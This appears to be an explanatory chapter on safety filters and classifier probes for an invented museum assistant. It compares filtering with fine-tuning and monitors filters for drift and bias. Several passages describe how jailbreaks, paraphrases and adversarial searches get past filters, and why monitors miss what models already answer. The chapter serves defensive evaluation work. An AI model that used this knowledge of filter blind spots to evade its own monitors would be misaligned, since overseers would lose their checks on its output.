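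The threshold can stop working even when AUC is unchanged. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking, and so the AUC, stays the same, but more harmless inputs cross the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC never changed by more than 0.0058 in any comparison.

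The repair takes little work and no new labels. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and moved the threshold until it again flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons of their first batch, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Duan prefers to map the new activations to the old ones, which restored the ranking of scores. But in all 27 of Shire and Kim's tests of one version of that method, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5.

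The stored set needs protection from harmful prompts. With a 1% allowance and 1,000 stored prompts, ten harmful prompts with high scores can use up the whole allowance and raise the threshold above the scores of nearly all the prompts the probe should catch. When Shire and Kim tried this, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

If the museum has a separate filter, rescoring old replies after a generator update would give the same scores, because neither the filter nor the text has changed. The museum needs to score new drafts from the updated generator. Whether or not the filter is separate, resetting the threshold on fitting replies controls only false rejections. To find out whether the filter still catches unfit replies, the museum has to test it on replies labelled unfit.

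### When conversations get longer or change form

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes classified users' inputs, so the study doesn't test reply filtering directly, but it shows in unusual detail what happens when conversations no longer resemble the training data.

The 3,175 training prompts were mostly short, and only 41 were multi-turn attacks. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The researchers chose thresholds using only short prompts, and counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They then tested on nine kinds of input, four of which were absent from the usual training data. They made the long inputs, which could approach a million tokens, by surrounding a request with computer code.

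The table gives error rates in percent. "Jailbreaks" are requests disguised to get past safeguards.

| Test inputs | In usual training data | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs wrongly flagged** | | | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | Yes | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
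| Short, about security | Yes | 11.4 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Multi-turn, about security | Yes | 8.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Long, ordinary | No | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short | Yes | 13.7 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Multi-turn | Yes | 63.3 | 35.9 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Long | No | 99.1 | 87.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
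| Jailbreaks written by a model | No | 47.6 | 43.4 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack because it gives all tokens equal weight. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 100-token request contributes only 1/9,000 of the average. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it still missed 88% of long attacks when trained only on short prompts.

Training on long inputs cut that to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. The rolling-window probe reached 3.0% without any long training data. It computes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so surrounding text can't dilute a harmful passage. Using the highest single-token scores instead caused more false alarms, since a longer text has more chances to contain a misleading token. One probe of that kind missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long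 harmless prompts, and a larger version flagged 82%.

Kramár and colleagues also had an automated system try about 2,500 probe designs. The best one had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the rolling-window probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using a probe for most prompts and sending Flash only the uncertain ones, about 8%, gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Training each probe from 100 random starting points and keeping the best on validation data reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points on average, much less than a better design did.

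The rolling-window probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, so attack length and form need separate tests. The overall score is a poor measure of performance on either. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks had a weighted error of just 3.53%, because false alarms on ordinary prompts counted so heavily in it.

The museum should report its error rates by number of turns. It can take test conversations in which a visitor mentions her wheelchair just before asking for directions, insert two, five or fifteen harmless turns between the two messages, and see when the filter starts passing a reply that directs her to the staircase. If accuracy falls as more turns are inserted, training on longer conversations should help. A simpler remedy is to store facts such as "uses a wheelchair" in a short note that the filter reads with every candidate reply.

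### New subjects

When the museum opens an exhibition on Viking ships, visitors will ask about things that aren't in the filter's training data. The filter may then produce more scores in the middle of the range, or flag messages that mention the exhibition at a higher rate. The change may also go undetected if the filter confidently passes replies it can't classify reliably.

Since the museum knows the opening date, staff can write likely questions a month ahead, label a few hundred of the generator's draft replies to them and add any missing rules. Unplanned subjects are harder, but staff should find most of them by grouping each week's messages by topic and labelling some from any group that is new or growing quickly.

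### When users look for gaps

Some visitors will test what they can get the assistant to write. Signs of this include many rewordings of one request in a single conversation and a cluster of accepted replies just above the threshold. Rewording a reply can also change the verdict when nobody is trying to fool the filter. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that safety filters' scores vary between paraphrases, and vary more in small models, so the museum should include reworded replies in its tests.

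The usual defence is adversarial training, in which people look for inputs that fool the filter and the team retrains it on what they find. A 2022 experiment by Redwood Research used models far weaker than today's, but it remains useful because Redwood later published a frank account of what had gone wrong.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used a generator to add one sentence to three sentences of fan fiction. A classifier with 304 million parameters estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced a physical injury, so a high score was bad here. The classifier's first training set had 166,210 labelled examples, about 10% of them injurious. When labellers were unsure, the team counted the example as an injury.

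The researchers made the filter as strict as they could without making the stories much worse. Contractors compared pairs of sentences for quality, and the team used their choices to estimate how often people would prefer the filtered output to the unfiltered output, where 50% means no loss of quality. The team chose the strictest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%. At that threshold, the filter accepted only sentences with an estimated injury probability of at most about 0.2%. It rejected roughly a quarter of harmless sentences, yet in a check on 5,000 new prompts, people preferred its output 49% to 50% of the time.

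A story can continue in many ways, so rejecting a quarter of the good continuations did little harm. The same false-rejection rate would be much more harmful when a visitor asks the way to the Roman gallery, because there may be only one good route.

There were three rounds of adversarial training:

1. Contractors wrote examples that they considered injurious but the classifier scored as safe. Labellers agreed that there was an injury in only 46% of the 1,492 used for training.
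2. A language model paraphrased these examples, and the team kept 12,514 versions that still got past the classifier.
3. Contractors edited existing examples with software that suggested changes, producing 4,904 more.

After each round, the team removed one ordinary example for each new example it had added, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data rather than the amount.

The filter became harder to fool. The time a contractor needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the software and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The filter did not improve on ordinary stories. Of 100,033 random test examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of them. With counts that small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Redwood Research estimated that finding one failure by random sampling would cost about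 $10,000, compared with $8 for a contractor using the software, which is a strong argument for having people search for failures.

Four months after announcing the results, the team took back its optimistic tone. It wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the project "fell well short" of its aim, which was to build a filter that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. After about 40 minutes with the editing software, one researcher had found an example in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

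Redwood Research also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. It blamed several of its own choices. The instructions rewarded contractors for getting the lowest possible score, so they described borderline injuries instead of obvious ones. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the software, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. The model was also too small to learn much from the examples.

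The museum can avoid the first two mistakes by paying testers for serious, unmistakable failures and retraining after each small batch. It should then bring in new testers who haven't seen the earlier examples, because the filter may have learned only to recognise the old testers' habits.

### Blind spots that generator and filter share

A filter and a generator built on the same base model may make the same mistakes. For this reason, Redwood Research decided against training a model to search for its classifier's failures. The team expected a searcher built on the same base model to struggle to find injuries that the classifier couldn't recognise, because both models would have learned roughly the same things, but they didn't test this.

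An unfit reply with a very high fit score is the sign of a blind spot shared by both networks. People can find these replies by reading samples of accepted ones. A judge from another model family can help choose which replies they read, although Iyengar's results show that different judges also make many of the same mistakes. Some blind spots come from missing information rather than limited ability. If a lift broke this morning and neither network has that information, retraining won't help, so the system should check directions against a current list of closures.

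### When replies turn bland

A strict filter or a badly chosen ranker can make an assistant's replies vague, and the error rates may improve as this happens. Possible signs in the logs are more fallbacks, the same sentences recurring, fewer replies that name a room or a time, and more visitors asking the same question twice.

The museum can test this more directly with Redwood Research's comparison, which shows people an unfiltered draft and the reply the system actually sent, in random order, and asks which is more useful. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about five points either way, small enough to detect a serious loss in usefulness. If people clearly prefer the unfiltered drafts, the museum should look at which suitable drafts the filter rejected. It can then loosen the threshold or give specificity more weight in the ranking.

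### When some groups get more rejections

An average false-rejection rate can hide a much higher rate for some visitors. Measured gaps can be large, but their causes are often unclear.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three safety filters on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%. Llama Guard also flagged 96% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26% for other regions. A list of sexual words matched 99% of the Central American sentences, so sexual content may explain much of that gap. The safety filters' rates are all high partly because every sentence had already been flagged by at least one older filter. Two students who read 500 sentences would have kept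 91% of those the safety filters flagged.

A model can appear to treat groups differently because the test contains different kinds of statements about each group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. Eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When the researchers used the same sentence and changed only the group, the gaps in false positives shrank towards zero, but the gaps in missed hate speech remained.

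Dialect results also depend on the test. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 reward models on mainstream American English and African American Language. On average, the models predicted people's preferences four points less accurately when software had translated the text into African American Language. All 17 scored the mainstream version of a reply above its translation, but only six favored the mainstream version in pairs written by people. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found that the direction and size of reward models' dialect preferences vary with the task and the model, so the museum can't assume its own filter has the bias reported for another.

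The museum usually won't know a visitor's dialect or background, but it can still test whether dialect affects the filter's verdicts. It can ask speakers of several dialects to rewrite 200 test messages, keep the assistant's replies the same, and count how often the verdict changes. Suppose the filter rejects 12 replies only when the message is in dialect and two only when it is in standard English. If dialect made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time.

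Adding both fitting and unfit examples in a dialect is a safer way to fix the filter's errors than lowering the threshold for that dialect, because the examples teach the filter to tell the two apart. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) warns that reduced sensitivity to a dialect also gives its speakers less protection.

A gap in rejection rates between groups can come from the generator rather than the filter. In the invented museum, wheelchair users get more fallbacks mainly because the generator writes more unfit directions for them. They still get worse service, but the generator is what needs fixing.

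### A monitoring schedule for the museum

The numbers below suit the invented museum's traffic and error rates. Another operator would have to work out its own.

| When | What the museum checks | What should prompt action |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour, by software | Flag rate, fallbacks, missing scores and waiting time, by language and number of turns | The flag rate doubles or halves compared with the same hour in earlier weeks, or missing scores rise |
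| Every week | 100 random rejected replies and 300 random accepted ones, shuffled together | More than 45 of the rejected replies are fitting, or at least three of the accepted ones are unfit |
| Every month | Hard negatives, lengthened conversations, paraphrases and dialect versions | A clear fall on any one set, even if the average holds |
| Every three months | A search for failures by new testers, and 400 usefulness comparisons | A serious failure that testers can repeat, or a clear preference for unfiltered drafts |
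| Before a new exhibition | A few hundred labelled drafts on the new subject | Errors well above the usual rates |
| Before a generator update | All the launch tests, including a shadow run | Any error rate outside the limits set at launch |

The weekly reading takes one person a little over three hours at 30 seconds a reply. Chance alone would produce three unfit replies among the 300 accepted ones in about one week in 40. If misses became four times as common, the alarm would sound in only about 45% of weeks, so staff should also add up the results over each month.

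The museum can resolve some alarms without retraining. If fitting replies still score above unfit ones but the error rates have changed, a new threshold is enough. If raters disagree about the replies that set off the alarm, the museum should revise the rules first. It should retrain when errors cluster on a subject, a group of visitors or a type of conversation and no threshold fixes them, when testers find a serious failure they can reproduce, or when a probe's ranking gets worse after a generator update.

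The new training data should include replies the filter accepted as well as those it rejected, so that it can learn from the bad replies it missed. The retrained filter must also pass the old tests, much as Anthropic checked that its retrained biology filter still caught harmful requests. A test set overstates the filter's accuracy once staff have used it to choose what to fix, so the museum should replace part of the set with newly labelled conversations each time it retrains the filter.

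## Filtering compared with fine-tuning alone

The hypothetical museum could use its labels to fine-tune the generator to write fewer unfit replies, instead of training a filter to check every draft. The generator's replies would then go out unchecked.

The simplest kind of fine-tuning shows the generator a context with an approved reply and adjusts the weights to make that reply more probable. The quantity it reduces is

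loss = −ln P(approved reply | context)

This formula doesn't use rejected replies. If 300 of the museum's 600 labelled replies are unfit, imitation uses only the other 300, while a filter learns from all 600. Other kinds of fine-tuning can use the rejected replies too. Preference training makes a fitting reply more probable relative to an unfit reply to the same message, so it would suit the museum's matched pairs. Reinforcement learning has the generator write its own replies, which a filter can score, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

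Fine-tuning and filtering can share most of their steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with human judgments, compares best-of-N with a training method that is also, confusingly, called rejection sampling. Both generate and score several replies, but the training method fine-tunes the generator on the highest-scoring replies instead of sending them to users. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) cites several other methods that train a model to imitate its own best-of-N replies.

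In principle, fine-tuning on approved drafts could replace a gate. For any given message, the approved drafts contain replies in the same proportions as a gate would send them, and the loss above is lowest when the generator's probabilities match its training data. With enough drafts and a flexible enough network, the generator would produce replies in those proportions on its first attempt, including the unfit replies that the gate wrongly accepts.

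Unlike fine-tuning, filtering adds cost and delay to every reply, but a filter is easier to adjust or replace and doesn't require access to the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues note that anyone who downloads an open model can simply remove its filter.

A filter is also limited by what the generator drafts. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) notes that selection can succeed only when the candidates include a correct reply. For the museum's hard messages, only 10% of drafts fit, so four drafts include a fitting one 34% of the time. Even a perfect filter would have to send the fallback for the other 66%. If fine-tuning raised that 10% to 77.5%, four drafts would include a fitting one 99.7% of the time.

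### Whether judging is easier than writing

The usual argument for a filter is that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says a large literature has repeatedly found this, but it also cites a study in which language models were better at writing test oracles (specifications of a program's correct output) than at identifying which oracles were right.

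*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes computational, factual and aesthetic gaps between generating and verifying. A finished sudoku takes much less work to check than to solve, people recognise names they couldn't recall, and they admire prose they couldn't write. For the computational gap, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can serve as a generator by testing one proposal after another, so the difference is the amount of computation the search takes. A reply filter only estimates quality, so selecting with it raises average quality but guarantees nothing about a particular reply.

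Giving directions in a museum involves little search. The generator usually has the information to write a step-free route and fails because it gives too little weight to a wheelchair mentioned four turns earlier in the conversation. Filtering is easier here because the filter answers a narrower question about a reply that is already complete. But to judge the draft "Go through the Greek hall and turn left", the filter needs the same information about the building that the generator needs to write it, including whether the Greek hall has steps.

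*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to verify correct responses accurately yet still be unable to generate them. One of its tasks is to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Finding such a route can require an enormous search, even though a proposed one is easy to check.

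Measurements on ordinary questions are less encouraging. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tested models on maths and broad academic knowledge. Picking the right answer from a list was much easier than producing it. Judging a single answer without seeing the correct one was almost as hard as producing the correct answer, and smaller models were worse at judging. A reply filter also has to judge without seeing a correct answer.

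Training a verifier seems to matter more than any natural advantage a model has at checking answers. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had an eight-billion-parameter model check and revise its own answers to hard science questions. It got 11.5% right without checking and 11.4% with it. After they trained a copy of the model as a verifier, accuracy rose to 42.4%.

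*Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression* (2025) compared models' scores for whole dialogues with people's. Scores from a model that only followed instructions correlated weakly with people's scores, and the model tended to give different dialogues the same score. The correlations were about 0.3 to 0.5 for a trained model with 1.8 billion parameters and about 0.8 for a trained one with seven billion. The museum therefore can't assume that its generator will detect its own mistakes when prompted to check for them.

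### Mathematics problems in 2021

The best-known comparison comes from Cobbe and colleagues, who had 7,500 school maths problems with written solutions for training and 1,000 more for testing. In the fine-tuning method, a generator trained on the written solutions for 20 passes and gave one answer to each test problem. The alternative used two networks:

1. They fine-tuned a generator for only two passes, to keep its answers varied.
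2. It wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and software labelled each by whether the final answer was right.
3. A separate verifier trained on those labelled solutions for one pass.
4. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one.

With the full training set, a six-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters. Adding the verifier improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The verifier did not help when the training set was small. Cobbe and colleagues believe it learned to recognise the correct answers to particular problems before it learned to recognise sound reasoning. Larger verifiers needed fewer training problems to outperform fine-tuning alone.

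The comparison used the same problems for both methods but different amounts of computation. Generating and scoring 100 solutions with two six-billion-parameter networks takes about seven times as much computation as generating one solution of the same length with a 175-billion-parameter network (200 × 6 ÷ 175). Generating more solutions didn't always help, since accuracy fell beyond 400.

The two methods weren't trained on the same labels either. Software labeled 750,000 solutions by checking them against the 7,500 known answers, and the fine-tuned model was never trained on the incorrect ones. No program can label conversation this way, so the museum would need human raters. At 30 seconds a label and three raters per reply, labeling 750,000 replies would take 18,750 hours.

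A filter also has less room to improve a conversational generator. 98% of the museum's drafts already fit, whereas the fine-tuned six-billion-parameter model solved only about a fifth of the problems. However, the failure with small datasets may no longer apply, since newer models can learn some classification tasks from a few hundred examples.

### A chatbot trained on its filter's corrections

Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2020 by using the same classifier for both in a chatbot. In the filtered version, the classifier checked the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and the system changed the subject if the classifier flagged either as unsafe. In the fine-tuned version, the researchers used the classifier only on the training data. If it flagged the last message or the reply in an example, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. They then fine-tuned the chatbot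 on the edited conversations and ran it without a filter.

People judged the safety of replies in 180 conversations designed to provoke the chatbot. Other people compared the original and modified chatbots in ordinary conversations and chose which they would rather talk to for a long time. The second classifier in the table was also trained on a large amount of text labelled by its predecessor.

| Version | Safe replies | Preferred to the original | Subject changes in ordinary chat |
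|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 55.0% | – | – |
| Fine-tuned on first classifier's corrections | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| First classifier as filter | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Fine-tuned on second classifier's corrections | 78.3% | 49% | 0.5% |
| Second classifier as filter | 83.9% | 51% | 0.3% |
| Filter also trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |

Filtering was safer than fine-tuning alone, whichever classifier was used. With 180 conversations, the gap of nearly 12 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap of under six could be. None of the preferences differed significantly from 50%, so neither method made the chatbot clearly less engaging. The wording of the replacement affected engagement more than the choice of method did. When the researchers fine-tuned the chatbot to give a bland apology instead of changing the subject, only 40% of people preferred it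 to the original, significantly below 50%.

In fine-tuning, the researchers had to choose how heavily to weight the corrected examples, much as a filter's user has to choose a threshold. At the lowest weight they tried, the chatbot changed the subject in 0.2% of replies to Reddit messages, and an automatic classifier flagged 7.5% of its replies. At the highest, it changed the subject 66.1% of the time and the classifier flagged 0.9%. Adjusting the weight was far less convenient than adjusting a threshold, because each weight required another training run, while a filter's user could have tried every threshold on one set of scores.

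In a test on smaller chatbots, deleting bad examples worked less well than correcting them. The automatic classifier flagged 6.8% of replies from a model whose original training data had its unsafe examples removed, and 0.2% from a model trained to change the subject and then trained to do so again during fine-tuning. A generator trained without hostile messages has no example of how to answer one. Likewise, a museum that deletes every conversation in which the assistant sent a wheelchair user to the stairs may delete most of its conversations with wheelchair users. It should instead replace each wrong reply with a correct one.

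Arora and colleagues found that Director, which builds the classifier into the generator, was safer than a generator with a separate classifier as a reranker. This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, but their filter could always change the subject, while the reranker had to pick one of the generator's own drafts. Director also learned from replies labelled unsafe, whereas Xu and colleagues' fine-tuned chatbot saw only replies to imitate.

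In the same experiment, freezing the language model's weights lowered Director's share of safe replies from 90.3% to 77.5%, close to the reranker's 74.6%. Most of Director's safety advantage over the reranker therefore came from using the labels to update those weights. On contradictions, freezing the weights made almost no difference (91.4% against 92.1%).

### Safety training with and without filters

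In 2025, Sharma and colleagues measured what filters add to a generator that has already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of a set of artificial attacks seeking chemical-weapons information without filters, and 95% with filters on requests and replies. The filters raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

The researchers also tested four versions of the system on a sample of prompts that paid attackers had written against an earlier set of filters.

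| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training and no filters | 16% |
| Safety training only | 14% |
| Safety training and a filter on requests | 2% |
| Safety training and filters on requests and replies | 0.5% |

Even the first version resisted most attacks, probably because the attackers had changed their questions so much to get past the filters that the answers were no longer very harmful. This early set of filters also had an unfair advantage because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved set refused about 1.74% and stopped even more of the attacks, though nobody had designed those attacks to beat it.

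Adding the filter on requests brought most of the improvement. Sharma and colleagues didn't report a version with only the filter on replies, so the experiment doesn't show how well that filter would have done alone. The two methods also learned from different labels, since the filters were trained on examples written for this particular danger, while the generator's safety training was general. The results are therefore strong evidence for adding filters to a safety-trained model, but they don't show that a filter makes better use of the same labels than fine-tuning does. LaMDA's results don't show this either, because its developers added the filter and fine-tuned the generator together.

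### Comparisons at equal data or compute

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares imitating n correct expert solutions with using n right-or-wrong labels on the model's own attempts. Answers can be up to H tokens long in both cases. In the worst case, imitation falls short of the best achievable result by at least an amount proportional to H/√n, while a simple method that uses labels falls short by at most about H/n. Quadrupling n therefore halves the first bound and quarters the second.

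The proof requires that the model's attempts at a problem vary in quality and that the model has a reasonable chance of doing somewhat better than its own average. Setlur and colleagues found that common models met both conditions on maths problems, and the researchers' experiments supported the theory.

This result favours using labels on bad drafts, but it doesn't favour filtering over fine-tuning. The better-performing methods include best-of-N, but also reinforcement learning, which changes the generator and needs no filter afterwards. Their advantage also grows with answer length, and the museum's replies are short. Nearly every draft fits on the museum's easy messages, so imitation should do well there. The hard messages, where one draft in ten fits, are closer to the conditions of the proof.

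Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, asked whether it is better to use a verifier once, during training, or on every answer. Each model wrote up to eight solutions to each of thousands of maths, science and programming questions, without access to the correct answers. The same model then judged every solution for consistency with the question, factual accuracy and correctness, up to five times on each criterion. A solution had to pass all 15 judgments to enter the training set.

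For a model with four billion parameters, this raised accuracy on two maths competitions by 10.0 and 6.7 points. The paper's headline gain of 16.7 points equals the sum of these two gains. In most settings, the trained models outperformed untrained ones that used the same verification on every answer, and they needed only one call per answer. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had smaller and less consistent gains.

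Filtering was essential for programming because training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse. But when there were few solutions per question, stricter filtering that required more unanimous judgments left too little to train on.

*Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) describes chat models fine-tuned on dialogues that had passed an evaluation or been repaired. The smaller version, with nine billion parameters, was meant to give humanlike replies with less visible delay.

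The museum would have to be careful about copying Lee and Liang's method. Of the 97,220 drafts that its filter approves in a day, only about 420 answer hard messages, and 200 of those are unfit. A generator that imitated the approved drafts perfectly would still write unfit replies to 48% of hard messages, or about 1,060 a day. That is fewer than the original 2,000 but far more than the 200 that get past the filter now. Leaving the filter on wouldn't help, because the generator would have learned to write only what the filter accepts.

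Staff can remedy this by checking the approved replies to hard messages, which they can recognise because the filter rejects most drafts written for them. Reading 420 replies would take one person three and a half hours. The museum should also generate extra drafts for these messages, or have staff write the replies, so that the training data contains enough examples of them.

Wu and Raghunathan combined training with checking. Their verifier wrote feedback on each failed solution, and the generator revised the solution, for up to 20 rounds. On hard maths problems, the eight-billion-parameter generator with a trained verifier solved 27.4%, compared with 17.8% for a single attempt by a model four times as large. On hard science questions, it answered 42.4% correctly, compared with 23.6% for a model about 30 times as large. The smaller model made far more attempts, so these comparisons don't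 hold computation equal.

For a fairer comparison, Wu and Raghunathan started with a generator that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve, then continued training it with feedback and revision. In the version below, the generator wrote its own feedback without seeing reference solutions.

| Problems solved | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 23.7% | 30.4% |
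| After the extra training | 29.8% | 39.4% |

Extra training alone added 6.1 points, feedback alone added 6.7, and the two together added 15.7. Using the same amount of computation for additional ordinary reinforcement learning added nothing. The combined gain may be large partly because the generator had been trained to use feedback. A filter that only accepts or rejects replies might add less, although the museum could get some of the same benefit by giving the generator the reason its draft failed.

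These three recent papers all concern problems with definite answers. The closest comparison for conversation is still the one from 2020, which tested a chatbot far weaker than current models.

### Both methods at the museum

Suppose fine-tuning cuts the share of unfit drafts from 2% to 0.5%, though the museum would have to measure the real figure. The filter rejects 1% of fitting drafts, as before, and catches 90% of unfit drafts from the original generator. Each message gets one draft, and a stock reply replaces any rejected draft.

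How well the two methods work together depends on which mistakes fine-tuning removes. If it removes all kinds at the same rate, the filter still catches 90% of what remains. At the other extreme, fine-tuning removes only mistakes that the filter would have caught. Of the original generator's 2,000 unfit drafts, the filter catches 1,800 and misses 200. If fine-tuning removes 1,500 of those 1,800, the filter catches the other 300 and still misses the same 200.

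The costs below count an unfit reply as 20 and any stock reply as 1.

| Method | Unfit drafts a day | Unfit replies sent | Share of sent replies unfit | Stock replies | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 0 | 40,000 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 500 | 500 | 0.5% | 0 | 10,000 |
| Filter alone | 2,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 2,780 | 6,780 |
| Both, independent errors | 500 | 50 | 0.05% | 1,445 | 2,445 |
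| Both, complete overlap | 500 | 200 | 0.2% | 1,295 | 5,295 |

With complete overlap, the filter's catch rate falls from 90% to 60% even though the filter hasn't changed. Staff who saw only that number might think the filter had broken. Fine-tuning is still worthwhile, because about 1,500 more visitors a day get a fitting answer instead of a stock reply. Many of them would be wheelchair users who had been getting no route.

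The result could fall below 0.05% if fine-tuning removed the mistakes that the filter misses, but there is little reason to expect that. Evidence from safety filters suggests a result nearer the top of the range. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that filters were weakest on the harmful requests that a safety-trained model would answer, and that pairs of filters usually missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. The museum should therefore plan for close to 0.2% until it has tested fine-tuning and the filter together.

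Training on replies that people wrote or checked can reduce the overlap, because those replies can correct mistakes that the filter misses. Training on replies chosen only by the filter can't correct those mistakes and could push the rate above 0.2%, as the earlier calculation shows.

According to the table, if errors are independent, adding a filter to a fine-tuned generator is worthwhile when an unfit reply is more than 3.2 times as bad as a stock reply. If the errors overlap completely, the ratio must exceed 4.3. If the museum could use only one method, the filter would be the better choice once an unfit reply was more than 9.3 times as bad as a stock reply. These figures ignore the computation required and apply to one threshold. A more lenient threshold would result in fewer stock replies and might make a filter worthwhile for milder mistakes.

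Filtering becomes more expensive relative to fine-tuning as traffic grows, because fine-tuning has a fixed cost and a filter has a cost per reply. Suppose fine-tuning and retesting the generator costs £3,000, and running the filter costs £0.0003 a reply. The two cost the same after 10 million replies, which takes 100 days at 100,000 replies a day but more than 27 years at 1,000 a day. Each new generator would need fine-tuning again, so the count toward 10 million would restart.

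### Choosing a method

The table below applies the museum's figures and the evidence above. Its numbers are rough and another operator should replace them.

When the rows favor different options, access to the weights matters most, because without it a filter is the only option unless the vendor offers fine-tuning as a service. The next most important factor is how much damage a bad reply could do. If the limit on delay is tight, a faster filter, such as a streaming one or a probe, is worth looking for before deciding against filtering.

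The invented museum has 600 labels, sends 100,000 replies a day and has visitors who can wait a few seconds. It considers an unfit reply 20 times as bad as a stock one. It should start with the filter. Staff can then use the filter's rejections to find the hard messages, and write or check a few hundred good replies to them. If the museum controls the generator's weights, it can fine-tune the generator on these replies, retest the filter on the new drafts, and use the filter and the fine-tuned generator together.

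| | Fine-tuning alone | Filter alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | Several hundred or more good replies, including many to hard messages | None to a few hundred, starting with a general model as judge | Enough to train each network and still test them on separate conversations |
| Traffic | Very high, so that checking every reply costs too much | Low, so that fine-tuning would take years to pay for itself | High, with a small filter or a cascade |
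| Latency limit | No time for any check | A few seconds for a check and a redraw | Time for one check, but seldom for a redraw |
| Access to the generator's weights | Yes | No | Yes, with time to retest the filter after each change |
| Cost of one bad reply, compared with a stock reply | Up to about 3 times as bad | More than about 9 times as bad, if only one method is affordable | More than about 4 times as bad |
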